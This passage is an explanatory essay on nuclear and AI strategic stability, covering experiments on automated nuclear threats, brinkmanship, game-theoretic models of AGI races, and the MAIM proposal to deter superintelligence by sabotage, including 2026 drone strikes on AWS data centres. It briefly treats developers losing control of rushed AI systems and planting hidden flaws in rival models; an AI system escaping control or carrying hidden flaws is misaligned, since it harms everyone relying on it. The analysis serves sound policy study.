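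The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. That could make a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less need to launch at the first warning. But the government kept the system secret, so it could not deter an attack. In 2019 the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based American equivalent. Participants in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argue that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not.

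Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned about a state that automates its weapons to support an aggressive threat. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war over a conquest is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy the leader's own country. A computer would launch whenever its conditions were met, unless its programmers had designed it to weigh the consequences.

To test whether this would sway a target, they gave British respondents a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia has announced that an AI system will launch automatically if its sensors detect a NATO attack. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

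| Respondents | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | Support for defiance about 9 points lower |

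The second survey left out a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision, which may explain its weaker result. The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they became more willing to back down without thinking nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with the other side, or that they expected voters to forgive a retreat more easily if the opponent was a machine. The sample was so small that the 9-point difference amounts to roughly ten people.

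Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit, whether or not it was automated. In the first survey, which began with a vague warning from Putin, 35 per cent of respondents thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent thought so, and support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among MPs, making a vague threat explicit shifted opinion by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it shifted opinion by only another 0.18. Explicit threats also increased public support for military spending, so a state that gained from one in a crisis might later face a better-armed opponent.

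### Would a rival believe it?

The scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, so they did not have to decide whether Russia was bluffing about automation. A real government would rarely have such confirmation. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a state would not share the system's source code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. Even a state that did share it could change the code or switch the system off after the inspectors left.

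A state could make its claim more believable by staging a test or announcing the system publicly, and its rival might learn more from spies. Circumstances also matter, since a leader who is losing a war or distrusts the army is more likely to take such a step than one with little at stake.

A threat can work even if the rival only partly believes it. In the game of Chicken, B should swerve if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that A's steering wheel is really gone. If each driver lost 100 instead of 10 in a crash, a 1 per cent chance would be enough. But such a low threshold would also make bluffing attractive, and a government that gave way to every unproven claim could expect many more of them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that target states could blunt nuclear threats by announcing that they will not back down. That may well work against a bluff, but if the system is real, both sides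 are then committed to not backing down.

### When nobody can call it off

A leader who gives up control can no longer respond to new information. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. A fully automatic system would have launched unless its designers had foreseen that error. It also could not accept a late concession or overlook a violation that both governments knew was an accident.

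The rival would have to guess what the software would classify as a violation. In the British experiment, deploying strike aircraft was enough to trigger a launch. A NATO commander trying to respect that limit would still need to know whether Russian sensors would register a patrol near the border, or an ally's training flight, as an attack.

Adding an override reduces these dangers but weakens the threat. If a rival thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the leader would stop the launch, the rival sees only a 5 per cent chance of disaster, which is too low to make B swerve in the original game of Chicken. Threats can also work through a shared risk that neither side fully controls, but the risk has to be large enough to frighten the rival and small enough for the leader to accept. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control of nuclear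 weapons, while Russia has not.

Governments are more likely to automate retaliation with weapons that seem less terrible. A state might let software retaliate against cyber-attacks on its data centres because people would respond too slowly, without intending to send a signal. It would probably keep the rules secret so that attackers could not exploit them. Its rival would then not know that retaliation was automatic, so the automation would give it no reason to hold back.

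## Brinkmanship and racing under a shared risk of disaster

No government could plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a blockade or a chip factory, because it would be destroying itself along with its rival. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that it can instead take a step that makes war somewhat more likely, such as sending warships to stop its rival's freighters or putting its bombers on alert. Whether war follows then depends on accident, panic and misjudgement. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It is believable because the government never has to choose war, only a risk of war that lasts until one side gives way.

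Brinkmanship means pressing a rival by raising a risk of disaster that both sides share and neither fully controls. A state engaged in brinkmanship can still back down at any point before the disaster happens, unlike a driver in the game of Chicken who has thrown out the steering wheel.

### How much risk a side will bear

Suppose a government values winning a dispute at 10, conceding at 0 and disaster at −90. If it holds out, disaster follows with probability r, and otherwise its rival gives way. Holding out is then worth 10(1 − r) − 90r, which is better than conceding as long as r is below 10 per cent. The general formula is:

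greatest acceptable risk = (win − concede) / (win − disaster)

Here the government would accept a risk of disaster of up to 10 per cent. Daniel Ellsberg worked out this measure in lectures on blackmail in 1959. It explains why the side with the bigger arsenal need not prevail once both sides can destroy each other. If conceding were worth −20 instead of 0, perhaps because it was defending its own territory, the government would accept a 30 per cent risk with the same weapons.

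Ten rounds of a crisis with a 2 per cent chance of disaster in each carry a total risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A government whose limit is 10 per cent would refuse that risk if it had to accept it all at once, but it might accept each of the ten steps. This can be rational, because the risks it has already survived no longer affect its decision. Holding out for one more round and then conceding is worthwhile if the government sees at least a slightly less than one-in-five chance that its rival will concede after that round. The same calculation applies in the next round, so a government that always expects its rival to concede soon can hold out for a long time.

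### Who gives way

Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) traces dangerous crises to uncertainty about resolve, meaning how much risk a rival will bear. If each side knew the other's resolve, the less resolved side would know that it was going to back down first, so it would do so before running any risk.

Suppose A has the 10 per cent limit from the example and thinks B's limit is equally likely to be 5 or 20 per cent. A can take a step that creates a 6 per cent risk of disaster unless B gives way first. If B's limit is 5 per cent, it gives way. If B's limit is 20 per cent, it stands firm, both sides run the risk, and A then concedes, having gained nothing. The step gives A an even chance of winning 10 and an even chance of an expected loss of 5.4. Its average value to A is therefore 2.3, so A takes it.

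A would leave B alone if it thought B was less than about 35 per cent likely to have the lower limit, even if B was in fact less resolute. The more resolute side therefore does not always win, and every government has a reason to look more reckless than it is.

Military strength matters too, though less directly. In a 2015 article, Powell modeled a limited conflict between nuclear powers in which states choose how much force to use. More force improves a state's chance of winning the local fight but also raises the risk of escalation. Autonomous weapons that act faster than commanders can follow might well have both effects.

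### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of brinkmanship. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The blockade could not remove the missiles already on the island, but it put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, partly by creating confrontations at sea that could get out of hand. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

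Some of the most dangerous events took place on 27 October, and neither leader ordered them. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. Another U-2, sampling the air near the North Pole, strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

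These are the chance events that Schelling's theory requires, but the leaders did not just wait to see who would back down first. Kennedy's advisers had agreed that the United States would bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down a plane. When one did, Kennedy held off. He and Khrushchev both looked for terms that the other could accept. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. A government would knowingly accept a one-in-three risk only if it thought nuclear war was at most twice as bad as winning was good, with both compared to conceding. It seems more likely that Kennedy had not chosen a risk that large and was trying to get out of it.

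Leaders also have to know about a risk for it to put pressure on them. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedo, or about the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet troops in Cuba had for use against an invasion. Both made the crisis more dangerous without giving Kennedy any more reason to compromise.

Rendall and colleagues relay a concern that an AI system programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided. For instance, it could have mistaken the loss of the U-2 over Cuba for a deliberate escalation by Khrushchev.

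### Why an AI race may be worse

A race to build advanced AI could also end in disaster for both sides, for example if a developer lost control of a system it had rushed to finish. Because this danger comes from the technology itself, it may remain after one side gives way, since the other may carry on building. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, the danger came from the confrontation and fell once Khrushchev gave way.

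Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this difference into a model and reaches a bleak conclusion: the size of the disaster does not deter anyone. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability π it is safe. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, receives a share S of the benefits. Their expected payoffs are:

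Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys if it would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether it leads or follows, so it cancels out. The state therefore deploys if V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], whatever the size of D.

Tan assumes that a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so waiting is worth about 0. If π now stands for the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, attacking is worthwhile only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. The worse a nuclear war would be, the higher this threshold is.

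If S = 0, π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 100, a state attacks in the nuclear standoff only if V, the value of victory, exceeds 120, but it deploys AGI once V exceeds 20. Raising D to 1,000 raises the nuclear threshold to 1,020 and leaves the AGI threshold at 20. With D = 100 and V = 60, a state expects to lose 30 by deploying AGI, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose 50 if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens, here between 20 and 120, the "suicide region", and it widens as D increases.

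### The assumptions behind Tan's result

Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys yet, because Tan assumes the rival will accelerate once the race is under way. In the nuclear standoff, by contrast, if one state waits, its rival also stays peaceful. The rival's behavior accounts for much of the difference between the two cases.

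If a nuclear rival were certain to launch a first strike with the same odds of success, waiting would also carry an expected loss of (1 − π)D, and the nuclear threshold would fall from 120 to 20. If an AI rival were certain to wait, the threshold for deploying AGI would rise from 20 to 120. Tan may still be right to treat the cases differently, because a nuclear power has a strong reason to stay peaceful when its victim could retaliate, while a state that deploys unsafe AI currently faces no comparable punishment.

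Both sides would gain a great deal by waiting together. In Tan's model, π rises as researchers spend more time on safety. If the two states in the example waited until π reached 0.9, then at V = 60 the winner could expect 34 and the loser −10. If they were equally likely to win, each would expect 12 instead of −30 or −50. A larger D makes this joint delay more valuable, so the size of the disaster does affect whether they want an agreement. However, neither will wait if it is sure the other won't.

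The cancellation also requires the two states to be equally careful. If a state thinks that its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, going first lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by a tenth of D. In the example, its threshold drops from 20 to 0. Such a state becomes more eager to go first as D grows. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and notes that the heads of several leading AI companies have justified their own haste similarly. Few governments trust a rival to be more careful than they are, but one that did would become more reluctant to go first as D grew.

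Finally, the argument requires the winner to take nearly all the benefits. If the follower could count on 40 per cent of them, the threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 100, and with an equal split nobody would gain by going first. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the benefits, along with a deposit that developers would forfeit if they deployed a system without independent safety certification. The deposit needed to close the gap completely is twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which Tan accepts is more than any company or state could pay. A promise to share is cheaper, but because of the commitment problem, the follower could not be sure that the winner would keep it.

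A short version of the argument from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in the suicide region today. Nobody has measured V, π or D, so this is a judgement and not a result of the model. It also assumes that both governments believe the winner would take almost everything, and the evidence for this is mixed at best.

### When restraint makes sense

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND model an earlier stage, when both countries are still deciding whether to accelerate. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear an extra expected loss c from accidents, misuse or war.

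With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the payoffs to one country are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 16 whatever the size of c, which cancels out as it does in Tan's model. But if the rival holds back, accelerating gains only 16 − c. When c is below 16, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is above 16, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither country gains by accelerating alone. Mutual racing is also stable, so the problem becomes whether each country trusts the other to hold back. In general, the threshold is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

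The table also shows how much trust a country needs to justify restraint. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it should hold back as well if q × c is greater than 16. When c is 30, q has to be above 53 per cent. When c is 160, q only has to be above 10 per cent. A worse disaster therefore reduces the trust needed to justify restraint. If q is zero, which is the case Tan studies, no disaster is bad enough to justify it.

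In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the beliefs used to justify racing, especially the belief that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. In the RAND study's terms, anyone who thinks A − B is enormous should also think c is enormous. That seems right for the danger of war, since a decisive prize would tempt the loser to attack. It is less obvious for accidents, which depend on how hard the systems are to control.

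Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that repeatedly choose their pace until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10, so that accelerating alone gains 6 if AGI arrives in that period. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per period, a country that must stick to one pace will hold back only if careful development earns it about 0.67 more than accelerating alone in each period before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn 6 more. Countries that can respond to each other need a smaller advantage. While AGI is still far off, the threat to accelerate in return can keep both careful, as long as both earn more by being careful together than by racing together. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer because less time remains to carry it out.

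### Can one state's caution help if its rival races?

In the RAND study, one reckless country is enough to inflict the full damage on both. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the danger depends on who wins. A state that races to superintelligence and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses gives up speed but may still win, and if it does, its system is safe.

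They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, against the value of a safe victory. When the winner takes everything, C = 1 means that catastrophe is as much worse than a safe defeat as a safe victory is better. A state should join a rival's pause if

C ≥ W × P × (1 − e^(−B)) / 0.15 − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. P is the rival's chance of winning if both behave alike. B equals 0.15/σ and measures how much racing improves a state's chances. σ is the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival is racing, 0.85(e^B − 1) replaces (1 − e^(−B)), which raises the threshold.

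For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. The payoffs in the brinkmanship example (10 for winning, 0 for conceding and −90 for disaster) would give a C of 9, so a government with those payoffs would be just above the upper threshold and should pause even if its rival races. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

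Even when its rival races, the cost of catastrophe (C) still affects a state's choice between racing and pausing. A pausing state keeps some chance of winning, about 18 per cent at the higher thresholds, and if it wins, its caution prevents a possible disaster. If "pausing" meant stopping altogether, that chance would be zero and C would not affect the choice, as in Tan's model. The case for restraint regardless of what the rival does therefore applies to slower and safer development, not to the complete halt that the word "moratorium" suggests.

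Roussel and colleagues admit that room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They expect it to grow as fear of losing control spreads, and cite opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence of what leaders would give up in a contest for supremacy. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

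In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result in a model where safety research catches up over time. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of what safety research can handle. Let λ be that risk per unit of time, treated as constant, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Then:

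- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race;
- if λ is between that and (1 − g)α, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, and slowing to the pace of safety research is.

At the upper limit, a company in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. It would give up some growth and part of its lead, but it would avoid the risk until the rival caught up. This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion, because the leader's own choices determine how dangerous the most advanced system is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments pursue much besides profit.

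### When the laggard gambles

A leader's caution can tempt a rival that is behind to race. Suppose, in Roussel and colleagues' model, that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses and the laggard races whenever C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, because fear of catastrophe is then strong enough to stop the leader but not the laggard.

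Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine this danger more closely in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. How much risk a lagging state takes depends on how bad it thinks losing would be and whether it is close enough to the leader for a gamble to succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Winning is worth 0, losing −0.5 and disaster −1, and deploying early carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster while waiting carries none.

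| Position | Chance of winning by waiting | Chance of winning by deploying early | Value of waiting | Value of deploying early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 10% | 15% | −0.45 | −0.525 |
| Close behind | 10% | 40% | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Level | 50% | 60% | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Only the state that is close behind gambles. The one far behind waits because it has too little chance of success, and the one that has drawn level waits because it has a good chance of winning safely. The choice also depends on hostility. If losing counted as only −0.3, the state close behind would wait too.

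Safety research can backfire in such a race. In that less hostile version, suppose researchers halve the risk of disaster from deploying early, to 10 per cent. Deploying early is now worth −0.25 to the state close behind, against −0.27 for waiting, so it deploys, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 10 per cent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect this problem when states are not yet using the riskiest technologies. If states are already using them, making them safer helps.

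China, which is months behind the United States in models and much further behind in computing power, could be in either of the first two rows. Policies that push it further back might remove its reason to gamble on an unsafe system, but they might also strengthen its motive for preventive war.

### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes down to whether a state can reduce the danger by its own restraint.

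| Model | Does holding back reduce the danger if the rival races? | Effect of a worse disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | No | None, if both are equally careful |
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Makes mutual restraint stable, and reduces the trust it needs |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if the careful state still wins | Can justify restraint even against a racing rival |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, while the careful side is ahead | Can justify a temporary slowdown even against a racing rival |

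The last two models fit the United States better than China. As long as American companies have the most advanced systems, a slowdown shorter than their lead would reduce the danger without letting anyone overtake them. A Chinese slowdown would do little to make American systems safer. Tan's argument therefore applies better to a state that is behind, or to two states that are nearly level, than to a clear leader.

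If restraint has to be mutual, each government must also believe that the other fears disaster. An American president who thought superintelligence might be uncontrollable, but who expected the Chinese government to ignore the danger, would put q near zero and might race anyway. Public warnings can help if the rival hears them and takes them seriously. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and that the leaders of several rival American companies soon backed the idea. This is evidence against the view that acceleration is inevitable, at least among those companies, though none of them can speak for the Chinese government.

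A pause might become unstable even if both sides began it in good faith. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that computing power keeps growing while development stands still, so a state that cheats late in a pause can advance faster and leaves its rival less time to respond. In Gan's illustrative calculation, a pause is worth keeping for about 19 months, or longer if checking compliance becomes cheaper.

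In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) lets each state sabotage the other, an option the other models leave out. When the United States and China interact only once, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but sabotage is the better choice for each, so both choose it. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated encounters or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it does not guarantee peace when states can also damage each other's programmes. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other countries.

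## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that this expectation will deter it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

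In their account, a rival would feel threatened both because the leading state could use its superintelligence to dominate everyone else and because it could lose control of the system, which might then destroy everyone. Rivals would therefore still have a motive for sabotage even if they believed a promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and states have good reason to do it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt make the weaker claim that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. The weaker claim is more plausible, since a threat deters only those who have noticed it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government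 seems to think this way so far. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching.

### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with spying on developers' messages, devices and offices. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers might steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), make chips fail more often or spoil a training run. Developers might blame bad luck, because training is unpredictable. Open cyber-attacks on cooling systems and power plants come next, then physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The most severe actions are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

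The proposal also includes measures to keep this standoff from turning into a war. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistook a cyber-attack for the start of a wider conflict. They would build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyber-weapons so that they would not need missiles. They would also allow inspections to help rivals tell an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its code.

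The most unusual condition is that states leave their AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They hope the AI standoff will delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept verification, but they don't want it to last for decades.

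This kind of deterrence demands a lot of both states. The threatening state must notice a dangerous project in time, recognise that the project has crossed a line, and be able to stop it. It must also be willing to act despite the risk of war, and its rival must prefer giving up the project to retaliating.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Satellites can find large data centres, but data centres are an imperfect guide to progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much as chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. The Modern War Institute at West Point compares the shock to that of the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik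 satellite in 1957.

A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, or it might miss a new design that did bring China close. Arnold adds that MAIM would give states a reason to spread false information that made their projects look less advanced.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility into rivals' progress makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would improve matters by encouraging inspections. They are right that the problem would exist without MAIM. But a government that has promised to attack at a certain point may start a war by misjudging its rival's progress. Without a plan to attack, it could make the same mistake for a while without that risk.

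It is also unclear how the inspections would begin. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI, a research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to sabotage a project that it needs inspectors to find. The state could instead threaten other targets until its rival let the inspectors in. A refusal would be easy to observe, but a government that took it as proof of guilt could be badly mistaken, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before 2003 showed.

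### Where to draw the line

The clearest trigger for sabotage in Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine a system that does research 100 times as fast as a person, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

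MIRI objects that this line is too close to the danger, because a state that waited until its rival had fully automated AI research would have very little time to respond. Automation also tends to increase gradually, so a government that tolerates a rival that has automated 80 per cent of its AI research will struggle to explain why 85 per cent justifies an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere. If it turned out to be faster, they argue, inspections would let states agree on earlier limits. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still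 seem unwilling to test the threshold.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state gives up very little by staying well away from an attack on the American power grid. To stay well clear of an unclear limit on AI research, companies would have to give up work they find profitable, and governments work they consider vital. Companies and governments would both have a strong incentive to go as close to the limit as they dared, where its vagueness is most dangerous.

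MIRI would rather limit chip production or the amount of computing power in one place, both of which outsiders can observe more easily. Such limits would leave more time to respond to a violation, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

Attackers may find it easier to slow an AI project than to end it. MIRI notes that developers watch training closely and can restart a damaged run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. AI chips would be harder to destroy in this way because they differ in design and many organisations operate them. A defender could also turn off the power before the damage spread. In the tabletop exercises the MIRI essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each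 other, but AI development slowed and never stopped. A few games are limited evidence of what real intelligence agencies could do.

Developers could also spread training over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to cool or expand, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also attack before construction was finished.

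A state that lost most of its chips could not run thousands of AI researchers at once, even if it had saved copies of its models. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this form of control, because developers would need less computing power to build a dangerous system and could use smaller sites that were easier to hide.

Sabotage might work without destroying anything. IAPS researcher Oscar Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The US armed forces might then be afraid to rely on the model, which would make it much less useful for gaining military dominance.

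Even effective sabotage might not deter a determined state. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. The state may therefore decide that it has little to lose by ignoring the threat.

Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state, giving up is worth 0 and a failed attempt is worth −10. The state will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 91 per cent chance of stopping it. If its rivals also did damage worth 50 to other targets when they stopped the project, a chance of about 63 per cent would be enough to deter it. Sabotage that only blocks the project must therefore be almost certain to work if the threat of it is to deter the state, and adding punishment means threatening a wider war. If fear of losing control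 of the AI reduced the value of success to 20, a two-in-three chance of successful sabotage would be enough without any added punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state that was determined to continue its project, because it could push the state towards less risky research methods and force it to spend money on protecting its data centres. They also say that a state that protected its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions. That inference is unsafe, because a peaceful state would also want to protect a valuable project that its rivals had threatened to destroy.

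### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The 2026 war with Iran provided some evidence of how well data centres withstand attack. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed this to customers, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP News, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The sites had fences, guards and cameras, which help against intruders but not drones.

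Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. AWS divides its UAE region into three separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones disabled two zones, and several large banks reported disruption.

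The damage lasted far longer than the initial outage. Disruption to a second zone in April made the whole Bahrain region unavailable. In September Amazon said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the zones in the UAE, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers lost data permanently. But after the March attack Amazon had urged customers to move elsewhere, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the region failed.

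These attacks support both the claim that data centres are vulnerable and the objection that destroying them may not stop the work they do. Banks can move their software to another country more easily than a developer can move a very large training run, because few sites have enough chips. An attack on one of those sites would probably cause a longer delay than the outages in the Gulf suggest.

The war is much weaker evidence about how a state would respond to sabotage of its AI projects. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military, and Amazon declined to comment on that claim. The United States was already bombing Iran, and the data centres were not on American soil, so this case doesn't show whether a similar attack on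 data centres in Virginia in peacetime would start a war.

But data centres can become targets for retaliation in disputes about something else. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles in response to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and the region was already offline. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI programme would have to expect similar retaliation against its own data centres.

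The attacks also made MAIM harder to sustain. The UAE is revising its plans for a large AI data-centre project and is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid such protection, but governments that have just seen missiles and drones disable data centres are unlikely to agree.

### Who would back down?

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either superpower would carry out a threat to destroy the other's AI industry. According to Mazarr's summary, they argue that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That many strikes may be unnecessary if only a few sites can train the most advanced models. But even a single missile strike on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers.

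The target could also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack with nuclear weapons. Faced with such a threat, Chinese leaders might decide to accept the risk of American dominance. The larger actions on the ladder are more likely than the smaller ones to stop a project, but threats to take them are harder to believe.

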